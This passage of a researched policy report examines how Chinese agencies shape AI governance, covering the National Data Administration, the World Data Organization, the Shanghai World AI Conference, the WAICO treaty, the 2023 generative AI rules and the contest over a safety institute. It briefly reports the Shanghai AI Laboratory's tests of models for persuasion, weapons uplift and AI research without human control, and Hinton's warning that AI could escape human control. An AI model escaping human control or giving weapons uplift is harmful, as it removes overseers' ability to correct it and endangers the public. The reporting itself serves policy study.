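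Sheehan has heard that one of the commission's vice-chairs leads a cross-government working group on AI, but he could not verify it. He also does not know how well the coordination works. It could mean settling disputes between ministries or little more than collecting their reports. It is unclear, too, whether the commission sees the Foreign Ministry's AI proposals before diplomats present them.

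### The National Data Administration

The planning commission also gained a data agency. In March 2023, the party and the State Council published the plan to reorganise the government, according to *What does China's newly launched National Data Bureau mean to China* (Xu, 2023). The National Data Administration (NDA) opened under the commission that October.

China officially treats data as a factor of production, like land, labour and capital. The NDA's job is to get more economic value out of it, partly by building a national market in which organisations can buy and sell data. The CAC had previously led on data, but mainly as a regulator. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Cory, 2026) quotes the analyst Tom Nunlist, who explained that the CAC would keep responsibility for security and the new agency would deal mainly with development.

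Sheehan suggests that the leadership may have chosen the NDA's first director, Liu Liehong, as a compromise because he came from the CAC. Liu had been a deputy head of the CAC, but Stokols (2026), in *China’s National Data Group 国家数据集团*, says he came from the state telecoms operator China Unicom. Liu had worked at both, and at the industry ministry, so his appointment is weak evidence of a bargain between the two agencies.

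The NDA matters for AI because developers need data to train models. They have used most of the public text on the internet, but factories, hospitals and power companies hold records that nobody else can collect. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) describes how the NDA has worked with 26 ministries to turn such records into usable datasets. Liu reported more than 500 petabytes of high-quality datasets by September 2025. The commission, which advises the US Congress, also found that private firms were reluctant to join the state-led market and that much of the data was low quality.

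In October 2026 the government set up a state-owned company, the National Data Group, with registered capital of 30 billion yuan. Its largest shareholder is the agency that manages state companies, and telecoms and electricity companies own most of the rest. In Stokols's view, the NDA sets policy and the company carries it out commercially. The company's general manager used to be a deputy head of the NDA.

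### Who sponsored the World Data Organization?

The World Data Organization held its founding meeting in Beijing on 30 March 2026. Unlike the World AI Cooperation Organization, it is formally non-governmental. SESEC's *World Data Organization Launches in Beijing as “WTO for Data”* (2026) reports that it had more than 200 members from over 40 countries, nearly 70% of them businesses. Its chairman is Tan Tieniu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and its secretary-general is Yang Jie, a former chairman of China Mobile.

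The organisation has support from the top of the party, whatever its legal status. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who oversees the planning commission, read a message from Xi at the meeting and promised China's support, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for enhancing global data governance* (2026).

The NDA was most likely the sponsor. Xinhua's *World Data Organization established in Beijing* (2026) mentions a preparatory committee but no agency behind it, so the case rests on indirect evidence:

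- Four days before the founding, the NDA's budget report mentioned a new department for international cooperation on data governance, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.
- The head of the NDA's research institute explained the organisation's purpose to the party newspaper People's Daily (Wang (2026), in *World Data Organization established to bridge global data divide*).
- In September the NDA announced that the organisation had opened a committee for data cooperation with Southeast Asia, as China Radio International's Hindi service (2026) reported.

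The CAC was involved by November, when it hosted a forum in Wuzhen with the organisation and the National Data Group. *世界数据组织与DONA基金会签署合作谅解备忘录* (Gao Kang, 2026) calls this the first international forum the organisation had hosted. The organisation also signed a cooperation agreement there with DONA, a foundation that oversees a system of digital identifiers, and reported having five branches, including ones for health care, shipping and energy.

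The World Data Organization has less power than its nickname, "WTO for data", suggests. The World Trade Organization's rules bind its members, which are governments and customs territories, while the World Data Organization can only study rules, suggest standards and advise companies. If a carmaker wanted to send repair records from China to engineers in Germany, the organisation might explain both countries' requirements and suggest a common format, but it could not authorise the transfer. The carmaker would still need to pass the CAC's security assessment if the records counted as important data.

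Tan says the organisation will help multinational companies reduce the cost of complying with different countries' rules. That would be useful to Chinese companies expanding abroad, even without binding agreements. Cory sees the organisation as part of a long-term effort to build an international digital order that favours China. But he points out that an earlier Chinese initiative on cross-border data has led to nothing further, and says the same could happen to the new organisation.

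### Taking AI+ abroad

The State Council made global cooperation one of the AI+ programme's six fields from the start, along with science, industry, consumption, public welfare and governance. It called for AI to be an international public good and for China to help developing countries build their AI capabilities.

A month later, on 23 September 2025, China presented a separate proposal at a UN development meeting. The *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) invites other countries to run five campaigns covering public services, science, industry, culture and training. It suggests, for example, using AI to diagnose patients in remote areas and restore cultural treasures. The text does not mention the planning commission, and the Foreign Ministry lists the initiative among its own positions.

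The foreign version leaves out some of the more sensitive parts of the domestic programme. At home, the State Council wants officials to use AI for public security and for identifying information online. None of the five campaigns in the foreign version covers policing or internet control, which makes the proposal easier for other governments to support.

The planning commission took a more public role at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, when it released the AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan with other departments. The plan sets out eight actions (full text in Yicai, 2026, *国家发改委发布人工智能合作发展行动计划*). China offers developing countries affordable computing services and proposes shared datasets in several languages, secure channels for moving data across borders and international open-source communities. It also wants countries to agree on technical standards and professional qualifications.

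| | AI+ plan | AI+ International Cooperation Initiative | AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2025 | September 2025 | July 2026 |
| Published by | State Council | Foreign Ministry | Planning commission and other departments |
| Main subjects | Science, industry, consumption, welfare, governance, global cooperation | Public services, science, industry, culture, training | Data, computing, open source, uses of AI, training, standards, safety, ethics |
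| Safety | Risk monitoring, warnings, emergency response, rules graded by risk | A general phrase about development and security | Sharing information on cyber threats, emergency cooperation, research on explaining AI |

The plan gives no budget, deadlines or amounts of computing power, so a government that wants the affordable computing cannot tell how much it would get. Another body may have to supply these details. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably" the to-do list of the new World AI Cooperation Organization, though the plan does not name the organisation. If that is right, the planning commission has written much of the agenda for an organisation that diplomats present to the world.

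### What "cooperation" delivers

On the same day, the planning commission released the third annual edition of *AI from China Benefits the World*, with ten success stories. Xinhua Silk Road's *Case collection released in Shanghai highlights AI-based global cooperation for mutual benefit* (2026) says the projects span more than 20 countries and cover farming, industry, energy and research. A Xinhua company produced the book under the commission's guidance. The commission's head, Zheng Shanjie, unveiled the previous edition himself, according to the Belt and Road Portal's *AI-themed case collection unveiled, highlighting global achievements in AI cooperation* (2025).

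China's national weather service developed a weather-warning system called MAZU, which shows what such a project can offer. Xinhua's *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026) reports that weather services in more than 40 countries have used it through the cloud. Seven countries, including Pakistan, Ethiopia and the Solomon Islands, have customised versions.

A small weather office can use the cloud service to get AI forecasts without buying the computers to run the model. Its forecasters still have to judge whether a warning is right and get it to people in time, and the office depends on its Chinese provider to keep the service running. A customised version can account for local conditions, such as floods in Pakistan or cyclones in the Solomon Islands. Running it on local machines may give the office more control, but the office then needs staff who can maintain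 it.

People in the path of a storm stand to gain the most, if accurate warnings reach them. The Chinese weather service gains partners and experience in other climates. Chinese companies may gain customers if the project needs more computers or cloud services, and diplomats get a good example to cite in speeches. The planning commission can report that AI+ is working abroad.

In a commentary written to answer Western criticism of Chinese AI, Xinhua says that projects like MAZU prove that Chinese models are effective, safe and affordable. The number of countries using a system is evidence only that many weather offices found it worth trying. To judge its effect, one would need to know how accurate the warnings were, whether people acted on them and what each country paid.

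Weather forecasting is a more favourable example than chatbots because nearly everyone wants better storm warnings. Xinhua argues that developers in poorer countries can build on Chinese open-source models and keep control of their own data. Basu objects that a Chinese model might still censor subjects such as the right to protest, wherever people use it. Both could be right, because running a model on a local server keeps the data at home but doesn't by itself remove any censorship the model learned in training.

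Cloud services carry a different risk. Cory argues that Chinese law can oblige companies to give the authorities data that the companies hold abroad, and that no independent court can stop this. He accepts that public evidence does not show whether China deliberately uses its companies' expansion to collect foreign data. A government considering China's offer of affordable computing would want to know who runs the servers and which country's law applies to them.

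Governments can also use Chinese AI without supporting China politically. Basu notes that developing countries use Chinese AI products selectively and, as of May 2026, had not explicitly endorsed China's diplomatic programme. Exports may therefore benefit Chinese companies more than they benefit the Foreign Ministry.

### Adoption targets and safety work

The State Council has set targets for more than 70% of intended users to adopt smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. It has set no numerical targets for safety, though it calls for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and names hazards such as biased algorithms and models whose reasoning nobody can follow. Planning officials who have to report progress can count new users much more easily than prevented accidents.

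The planning commission's international work has the same emphasis, though its July 2026 plan is more specific about safety than the September 2025 initiative. The plan proposes that countries share information on cyber threats, help one another in emergencies and exchange good practice through an open platform. The proposals are useful, but the commission has not said who would run the platform or what information countries would have to report.

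CAICT has gone further than this by testing actual models and publishing unflattering results. Its work also serves the industry ministry's interest in selling AI, because testing products for faults makes them easier to sell. A bank will hesitate to buy an agent that leaks customers' details, and a software company does not want a coding assistant that writes insecure programs.

This commercial motive is weaker for rare but catastrophic risks. Few customers will pay more for a chatbot because it refuses to help with a biological weapon, and a serious test might delay a model its developer is eager to release. CAICT could still run such tests for the government, and the companies' commitments on advanced AI give it a reason to. A company holding back a profitable model because of CAICT's findings would be the clearest sign that safety can outweigh sales.

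## What does Shanghai gain from hosting AI diplomacy?

Hosting the World AI Conference brings Shanghai investment and the attention of national leaders. It has also helped make the city the chosen seat of a new intergovernmental organisation. The planning commission and the industry ministry both published their 2026 plans for international AI cooperation at the conference. Shanghai's researchers have some influence on what visitors discuss there, particularly on the risks of advanced AI, but national leaders and diplomats made nearly all the visible decisions about the new organisation.

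### From trade fair to diplomatic meeting

Shanghai held the first World AI Conference in September 2018. National ministries and the city founded it to connect AI companies, researchers and developers, according to Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*. It had seven sponsors: the planning commission, the science ministry, the industry ministry, the CAC, the Chinese academies of sciences and engineering, and the Shanghai government. The Foreign Ministry was not one of them. The city's economy commission, SHEITC, lists the seven in *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018), as does USITO, a group representing American technology companies in China, in *China’s top leadership endorses artificial intelligence* (2018).

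The conference had a political side even then. In a letter to the conference, Xi offered to cooperate with other countries on AI and mentioned problems of law, security, employment and ethics. Li Qiang, then Shanghai's party secretary and now premier, read it aloud. Li's own speech was mostly about Shanghai, which he wanted to become a centre for AI research, applications and talent.

In 2024 the organisers added a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, whose name is now part of the conference's official name. The Foreign Ministry most likely became a host that year, since diplomats would need to invite other governments. It was a host by 2026, when China Daily's *Shanghai to host pioneering international AI conference* (2026) named it first among the organisers.

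It is less clear whether the CAC is still a host. China Daily does not mention it, but the newspaper names only examples and says that 12 national ministries and commissions would take part. The CAC's own conference in Wuzhen would be a reason to withdraw from Shanghai's, but the CAC sponsored both in 2018.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National hosts | Planning commission, science ministry, industry ministry, CAC, two academies | Foreign Ministry, planning commission, industry ministry, education ministry, science ministry, possibly others |
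| Senior Chinese speakers | Li Qiang, as Shanghai party secretary; Vice Premier Liu He | Xi Jinping |
| Foreign participation | Experts and entrepreneurs from nearly 40 countries and regions | Officials from 102 countries and international organisations |
| Companies | More than 200 | 1,117 |

The 2018 and 2026 figures for foreign participation count different things, so comparing them exaggerates the growth. The 2018 figure counts the places that individual participants came from, while the 2026 figure counts both governments and international organisations. About 80 countries and organisations attended the High-Level Meeting itself, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

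The change in who attends is easier to see. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, came in 2026, as did the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand. Shanghai's vice-mayor, Chen Jie, called the conference China's first high-level diplomatic event on AI, according to China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). Ministers had attended earlier conferences, so Chen was probably referring to the presence of Xi and foreign leaders.

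### Which city agencies do the work

The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (SHEITC) runs the city's industrial policy and is the local counterpart of the industry ministry. It usually works to attract companies, support industrial projects and help local firms find customers, and a trade fair serves the same purposes. Donghao Lansheng, a city-owned events company, operates the conference.

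The city's Foreign Affairs Office handles visits by foreign officials, protocol and relations with the consulates in Shanghai. It follows the Foreign Ministry's policy guidance but answers to the city's leaders. The commission could manage most of a conference for companies and engineers, but when a foreign prime minister attends, the city also needs people who can arrange meetings, security and seating with several governments.

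SHEITC probably judges a conference by the investment and new companies it attracts, and the Foreign Affairs Office by the rank of the guests and the absence of embarrassing incidents. No public account describes a disagreement between the two agencies, and neither has the authority to state China's position on AI.

### Orders, investment and attention

The organisers estimated that the 2026 conference produced 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion) in intended purchases, 25% more than in 2025. These may not all become contracts, and the city has not published how many of the 2025 ones did. Shanghai's share is also hard to judge from this total, because exhibitors came from across China and abroad.

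The projects signed at the closing ceremony are closer to what a city government wants. Companies and agencies agreed on 32 projects in Shanghai, worth more than 40.9 billion yuan, in AI infrastructure, agents, robots and scientific research. China Unicom also announced that it would spend more than 25 billion yuan on computing and AI services in the city. Some of this investment would probably have come to Shanghai anyway, because officials often hold back announcements for a big event.

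Companies that exhibit may not profit even if the market for Chinese AI is large. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that giving models away helps them spread but makes it hard to charge for them. If she is right, Shanghai may gain more from data centres, robots and services than from the models that draw the crowds.

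The conference also gives the city's officials regular access to national leaders. The premier or the president has opened it each year since 2024. Hosting them successfully presumably helps a municipal official's career, though nobody can measure the effect.

Hosting the new organisation's headquarters would also bring Shanghai permanent staff, visiting delegations and meetings outside the conference season. The city already has one intergovernmental institution, the New Development Bank, which the BRICS countries founded. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes Beijing as the political centre for data governance and Shanghai as the international centre for AI. This is SESEC's interpretation, and the government does not seem to have announced any plan to divide the roles this way.

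### The Shanghai Declaration

Premier Li Qiang opened the 2024 conference on 4 July, and the conference issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance the same day. The declaration's five parts cover AI development, safety, governance, public participation and education, and the use of AI to improve people's lives.

The Declaration's part on safety mainly covers protecting data, preventing misuse and building systems that people can review, monitor and trace. The last of these had already appeared in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative nine months earlier. The Declaration also supports the UN as the main channel for AI governance, which is the Foreign Ministry's usual position. The Declaration is a conference statement, so it does not bind the governments that attended.

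The Declaration is named after Shanghai, but little in its text is specific to the city. The text closely resembles earlier national documents, which suggests that officials in Beijing wrote or at least approved it. Shanghai still benefits from the name, because diplomats mention the city whenever they list China's contributions to AI governance.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai's best claim to influence over the content of AI policy is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020 with the city's backing. The lab develops its own models and studies how to test and control them. Its director, Zhou Bowen, told the 2024 conference that safety and capability should advance at the same pace, and argued that capability had so far advanced much faster.

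Under the laboratory's 2025 risk framework, written with Concordia AI, developers identify possible dangers, set thresholds, test the model against them, add safeguards and assign responsibility for the whole process. A model that crosses a "yellow line" threshold needs stronger safeguards and a more limited release, while one that crosses a "red line" should not be developed further or released until its developer has dealt with the danger.

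This is much more specific than the safety commitments Chinese companies signed in December 2024. But the framework is voluntary, and the laboratory cannot make another company stop.

The laboratory also used the method to test a range of Chinese and foreign models in 2025. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for carrying out AI research without human control. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion because they were good at changing people's minds. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical weapons. Those models are now well over a year old, so the results are better evidence of the laboratory's willingness to test for such dangers than of the risk today.

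The conference gives this work an audience. Concordia AI has organised forums there on the safety of frontier models, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who warns that AI could escape human control, spoke in 2025. Foreign researchers can meet Zhou's staff in Shanghai without any government arranging official talks. The laboratory's ideas can also reach national rules through the CAC working group that Zhou chairs, though none of the standards the group has made public so far contains the laboratory's red lines.

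### How China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on behalf of the central government at the opening of the conference on 26 July 2025. The government said it was considering Shanghai for the headquarters. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that ministerial-level officials from more than 30 countries took part in that year's events.

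Xi first formally presented the proposal at a multilateral summit on 1 November 2025, when Asia-Pacific leaders (APEC) met in Gyeongju, South Korea. He hoped the organisation would help countries cooperate on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The treaty later listed these three subjects together as one of the organisation's functions.

Representatives of 29 states signed the treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before the conference opened. Wang Yi signed for China, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of the month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, received representatives of five of them, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign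 Representatives* (2026).

Of these 37 countries, 16 are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population, though China itself makes up a large part of both. The United States and the European Union countries are not members. Neither are India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which belong to BRICS, or Thailand, whose prime minister attended the conference.

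Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence gave China's project useful recognition, but WAICO is not a UN body. Its members could use it to support the UN's discussions on AI, as the treaty intends, or to prepare common positions beforehand.

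### How the organisation is supposed to work

According to the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), the treaty gives WAICO two main organs. A Council of all member states takes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual meeting, and may create subsidiary bodies and admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers.

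The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision, provided at least two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, for example, at least 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, 18 votes would be enough. Magliveras mentions no veto for China or any other country, so the other members could in principle outvote China.

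Money may give China more influence than its vote does. Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the UN's Universal Postal Union, which divides countries into classes, and the Council can take account of members' level of development. WAICO may also accept money from governments, companies and individuals and earn revenue from projects, as long as the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. If China pays for most of the training and computing that members want, its officials will have a large say in what WAICO does without winning any votes.

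Any state may apply to join, and a member may leave after giving at least a year's notice. Kazakhstan's president has offered to host a regional office for Central Asia, according to Caixin Global.

### How much of the treaty is about safety?

The treaty gives WAICO four purposes. One is for members to address AI's risks together and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy. The other three are to make human-centred AI available to all, expand cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, and narrow the gap in access between countries.

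The six functions, which describe what WAICO will actually do, are even more weighted towards development:

- match countries that need AI products and services with those that can supply them
- help members build their AI capabilities
- coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- support joint research and open-source AI
- promote global AI governance in line with the UN's work
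- cooperate with other international organisations

None of the functions mentions safety. If members chose, the third could include common tests for dangerous models, and the fifth could include talks on catastrophic risks. The treaty also limits WAICO to civilian AI, so it has no role in keeping weapons under human control. SESEC summarises the organisation's three work priorities as building capacity, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN, with no mention of safety there either.

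Xi's promises at the conference were mostly about development too. China will offer 5,000 training places to people from developing countries over five years and set up centres for AI applications with regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League. It also promised to extend the MAZU weather-warning system. Hun Manet, Cambodia's prime minister, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, which suggests some members joined for this kind of help.

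According to Caixin Global, Guterres called for countries to recognise one another's standards for testing models, identifying risks and deciding who is liable for harm. The treaty does not provide for this. WAICO could work on such standards under its third function, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory would be an obvious source of technical help.

Outside experts disagree about how much the organisation will affect rules. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava, sees it so far as a way to group AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and believes observers may be wrong to treat it mainly as a body for setting norms. She thinks it may help China find partners, support at the UN and customers for its AI. She adds that WAICO could improve safety if it encouraged stricter testing, since some studies have found leading Chinese models easier to trick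 into harmful behaviour than their Western rivals.

Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 is more worried about norms. He argues that an organisation can change what governments regard as normal by training their officials, setting standards and building networks. He thinks WAICO can spread China's preference for state control of information without replacing existing institutions, because its members can promote that preference elsewhere. Blablová and Caster could both be right, since training courses and technical projects can also pass on rules. The list of functions supports Blablová's description of what WAICO will do first. Caster's fear would be supported if members copied Chinese content controls after taking part.

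### What existed by December 2026

The treaty takes effect once three states have ratified it. The National People's Congress Standing Committee (2026), which acts for China's legislature between its annual sessions, ratified it on 6 November. Three days later, Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry said that China was the first to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members, one more than on SESEC's list. Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026) reports that Guo also said China was still working to get the organisation running. He promised a focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

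On 18 November, Russia's government published its acceptance of the treaty creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* by the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026). The treaty needs one more acceptance to enter into force, unless another signatory has already accepted it unnoticed.

Magliveras warns that with such a low threshold, WAICO could begin work quickly but with very few members, while most signatories put off ratifying. If it started with three members, two could hold a meeting and take decisions if they agreed. The number of ratifications over the next year will therefore be a better sign of support than the number of signatures.

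### Does Shanghai make policy?

Most of the evidence suggests that the central government directs the AI diplomacy that Shanghai hosts. The premier proposed WAICO, Xi promoted it, the foreign minister signed the treaty and the national legislature approved it. Foreign Ministry officials collected the later signatures and answer journalists' questions about WAICO. Even the conference is partly a national project. Zhou Haibing, a deputy head of the national planning commission, explained its aims to the press in 2026. Sixth Tone quotes Wang Tianchan of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, who took Xi's attendance as a sign that the event matched national priorities.

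There is some evidence on the other side. The city had built up the conference for six years before the Foreign Ministry's High-Level Meeting joined it, so the diplomats took over an event that already had exhibitors, foreign guests and experienced staff. Li Qiang, who led Shanghai when the conference began, proposed WAICO there seven years later. He may have suggested the city because he knew what it could do, or the central government may have preferred a place with good international connections.

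Shanghai has also made AI policy at home. In 2022 it adopted a regulation to promote the AI industry, one of the first by a Chinese local government. The regulation provides for closer checks on high-risk products and lighter treatment of the rest. The central government often watches local experiments before it acts nationally, so the city can influence domestic rules and perhaps, indirectly, what Chinese diplomats can offer abroad. However, no document links a Chinese diplomatic position to Shanghai's regulation.

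The city's influence is therefore strongest where Beijing needs a venue, an organiser or technical knowledge. Shanghai's staff can decide which companies get a good stand and have some say in which researchers speak. Zhou's laboratory can propose tests that diplomats would not know how to design. Zhang Guoqing's appointment as party secretary could give Shanghai more weight in national discussions or bring its AI diplomacy under closer central control.

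## Where have Chinese agencies competed over AI, and who settled it?

Chinese agencies rarely argue about AI in public. In the clearest reported contest, several groups hoped to run a national AI safety institute in 2024, but Sheehan's account of the government agencies' involvement relies on unnamed sources. In 2023, the CAC's draft rules on generative AI became much softer before six other agencies signed them, but no public record shows what those agencies asked for. Different parts of the government also back three international organisations whose work overlaps, though so far they seem to cooperate more than they compete.

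### The 2023 rules on generative AI

The CAC published its draft rules on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They would determine how much legal risk a Chinese company took on by offering a chatbot. They would also show how far the CAC, which polices online content, could set the rules for a technology that other ministries wanted to promote.

The draft, available in English in Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Translation*, makes the CAC's aims fairly clear. Companies would be responsible for their chatbots' output as if they had produced it themselves. All output would have to be "true and accurate" and reflect the party's Socialist Core Values. Companies could hardly have guaranteed accuracy, because language models sometimes generate false statements. The industry ministry, the science ministry and the planning commission had reason to want lighter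 rules, since their job is to develop technology and the economy. This is an inference from their duties, because none seems to have published comments on the draft.

The final text, dated 10 July, relaxed many of the obligations that companies would have found hardest to meet. *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by the legal researchers Sun and Zeng, compares the two versions in detail. The law firm Cooley's *China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) also notes the changes to the rules on users' identity and profiling.

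| Subject | CAC draft, April 2023 | Text signed by seven agencies, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public | Exempts organisations that offer no service to the public |
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Banned output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, remove it and report it, with no three-month deadline |
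| Security assessment | Before any service opens to the public | Only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' identity | Companies must ask for real identities | No such requirement |
| Profiling of users | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Penalties in the rules themselves | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and suspension or termination of the service | Suspension of the service, with no fines |

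The changes on training data and banned output probably mattered most to developers. A company that trains a model on billions of web pages cannot check that each one is true, so almost any developer would have broken the draft rules. Under the final text, developers have to show that they took reasonable steps. The draft's three-month deadline would have been hard to meet because users can rephrase a question in many ways, and a retrained model may still give the banned answer to some of them.

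The narrower scope helped a different group of organisations, those that use AI models only internally. For example, a hospital that uses a model only to help its own doctors write notes no longer has to follow the rules. The CAC's public WeChat account later published an expert's opinion in favour of such internal use.

Some of the other concessions were smaller than they look. The draft had based the identity requirement on the Cybersecurity Law, which stayed in force. The draft's fines applied only where existing laws set no penalty, and 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) would have mattered little to a company like Baidu. The security assessment still covers services that can influence public opinion, which could include almost any popular chatbot.

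The final text also says more about promoting AI. One article calls for "equal emphasis on development and security". Others encourage companies to find new uses for AI, share computing resources and help build public collections of training data. According to the translation in Digital Policy Alert's *China*, the final rules also cite the law on scientific and technological progress, alongside the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information that the CAC had cited in April. These additions closely match the work of the planning commission and the science and industry ministries. Sun and Zeng conclude that the process left the CAC with a less prominent role.

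But the CAC kept its political controls. Chatbots still have to uphold the Core Socialist Values, and users now have to as well. The CAC can have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules, and companies must give inspectors technical help and data.

Companies supplied some of the pressure for the changes. Sun and Zeng list Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and three other technology companies among those that gave feedback, along with research institutes affiliated with the industry ministry. They infer that this feedback influenced the final text, but they cite nobody who took part in the drafting. The ministry's views could have reached the CAC through the institutes, though the institutes' staff may have been speaking only as technical experts.

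China's leaders were also moving toward lighter regulation. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) connects the softer text with the party's wish to revive growth after its COVID-19 lockdowns. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), contributor Kristy Loke describes a State Council message telling regulators to keep their prohibitions narrow and avoid deterring innovation. The premier also publicly supported China's big internet companies in the week the rules came out, according to the newsletter Pekingnology.

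The timetable fits two accounts of who softened the rules. The public consultation closed on 10 May, and the CAC approved a text internally on 23 May, according to Sun and Zeng, but the rules were not published until July. The May text is not public. If it already contained the softer clauses, the CAC had probably given way to companies or the leadership before the other agencies signed. If the clauses changed later, the other agencies may have bargained for them. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) describes three months from draft to final rules as unusually quick, so any bargaining did not delay them long.

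Seven agencies signed the final text, with the CAC first. The CAC kept its registration system, through which 11 companies had reportedly gained approval to offer services to the public by 4 September. The economic and technology agencies got articles that supported their work. The leadership's renewed interest in growth probably set the general direction, but no public source names a leader who ruled on particular clauses.

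### The contest over an AI safety institute

AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that study AI's risks, and some test advanced models. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. A year later, an international network of these institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. The network's ten founding members included the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. Some Chinese experts joined individual sessions, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

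Sheehan writes that China did not want to be left out of the network. Foreigners working on AI policy, whom he does not name, had told the Chinese side that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. According to Geopolitechs, members of the Chinese delegation to the Paris summit believed that Washington was using the network to settle AI testing methods among Western countries. An institute could give China a voice in those methods, and it might also bring money, staff and regular contact with foreign governments to the Chinese agency that owned it.

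Researchers led the campaign for a Chinese AI safety institute. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea in response to the American AI researcher Max Tegmark. In July, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called for one, as ChinaTalk's *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?* reports. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu. That month the party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks it should cover or who should run it.

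Several groups then tried to claim the role. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, describe new institutions in Beijing and Shanghai and websites presented as representing a Chinese safety institute. Zeng Yi, the Academy of Sciences researcher who had served on the UN's advisory body, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he presented a slide about a similar national network at the UN. He also became head of a safety institute for the city of Beijing.

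These public bids came from researchers and local institutions. The evidence that central agencies competed too is much weaker. Sheehan heard that different parts of the bureaucracy wanted to own the institute and that the government debated the matter through the late summer and autumn of 2024. He does not name his sources or the agencies, or say what each agency proposed.

There are other possible reasons for the delay. In February 2025, DigiChina found that observers were speculating about friction between agencies, but also about foreign organisers' preference for like-minded members. Chinese officials might also have feared the embarrassment of creating an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina concluded that the story was unclear. More than one of these explanations could be true, since officials who doubted that China would be invited had little reason to hurry a difficult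 decision.

The government's answer was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which held its launch event in Paris on 11 February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit. It is a network of eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
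- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under the industry ministry

The network included most of the leading institutions without giving any of them sole ownership. Singer and colleagues conclude that this structure let the government avoid choosing among them. The new Beijing and Shanghai safety institutes are not members, although Zeng is one of CnAISDA's listed experts. CCID's membership surprised Singer and colleagues most, because it had done little international work on AI policy. They suggest that it may provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or advocate for development in a group otherwise concerned with safety. None of the eight members belongs to the CAC or the Foreign Ministry, though the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying became CnAISDA's most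 prominent advocate.

It is still uncertain which agency backs CnAISDA. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues thought the planning commission might have supported it. Sheehan writes that the network is not formally part of the government, but that he and others heard it was under the commission. He again does not name his sources.

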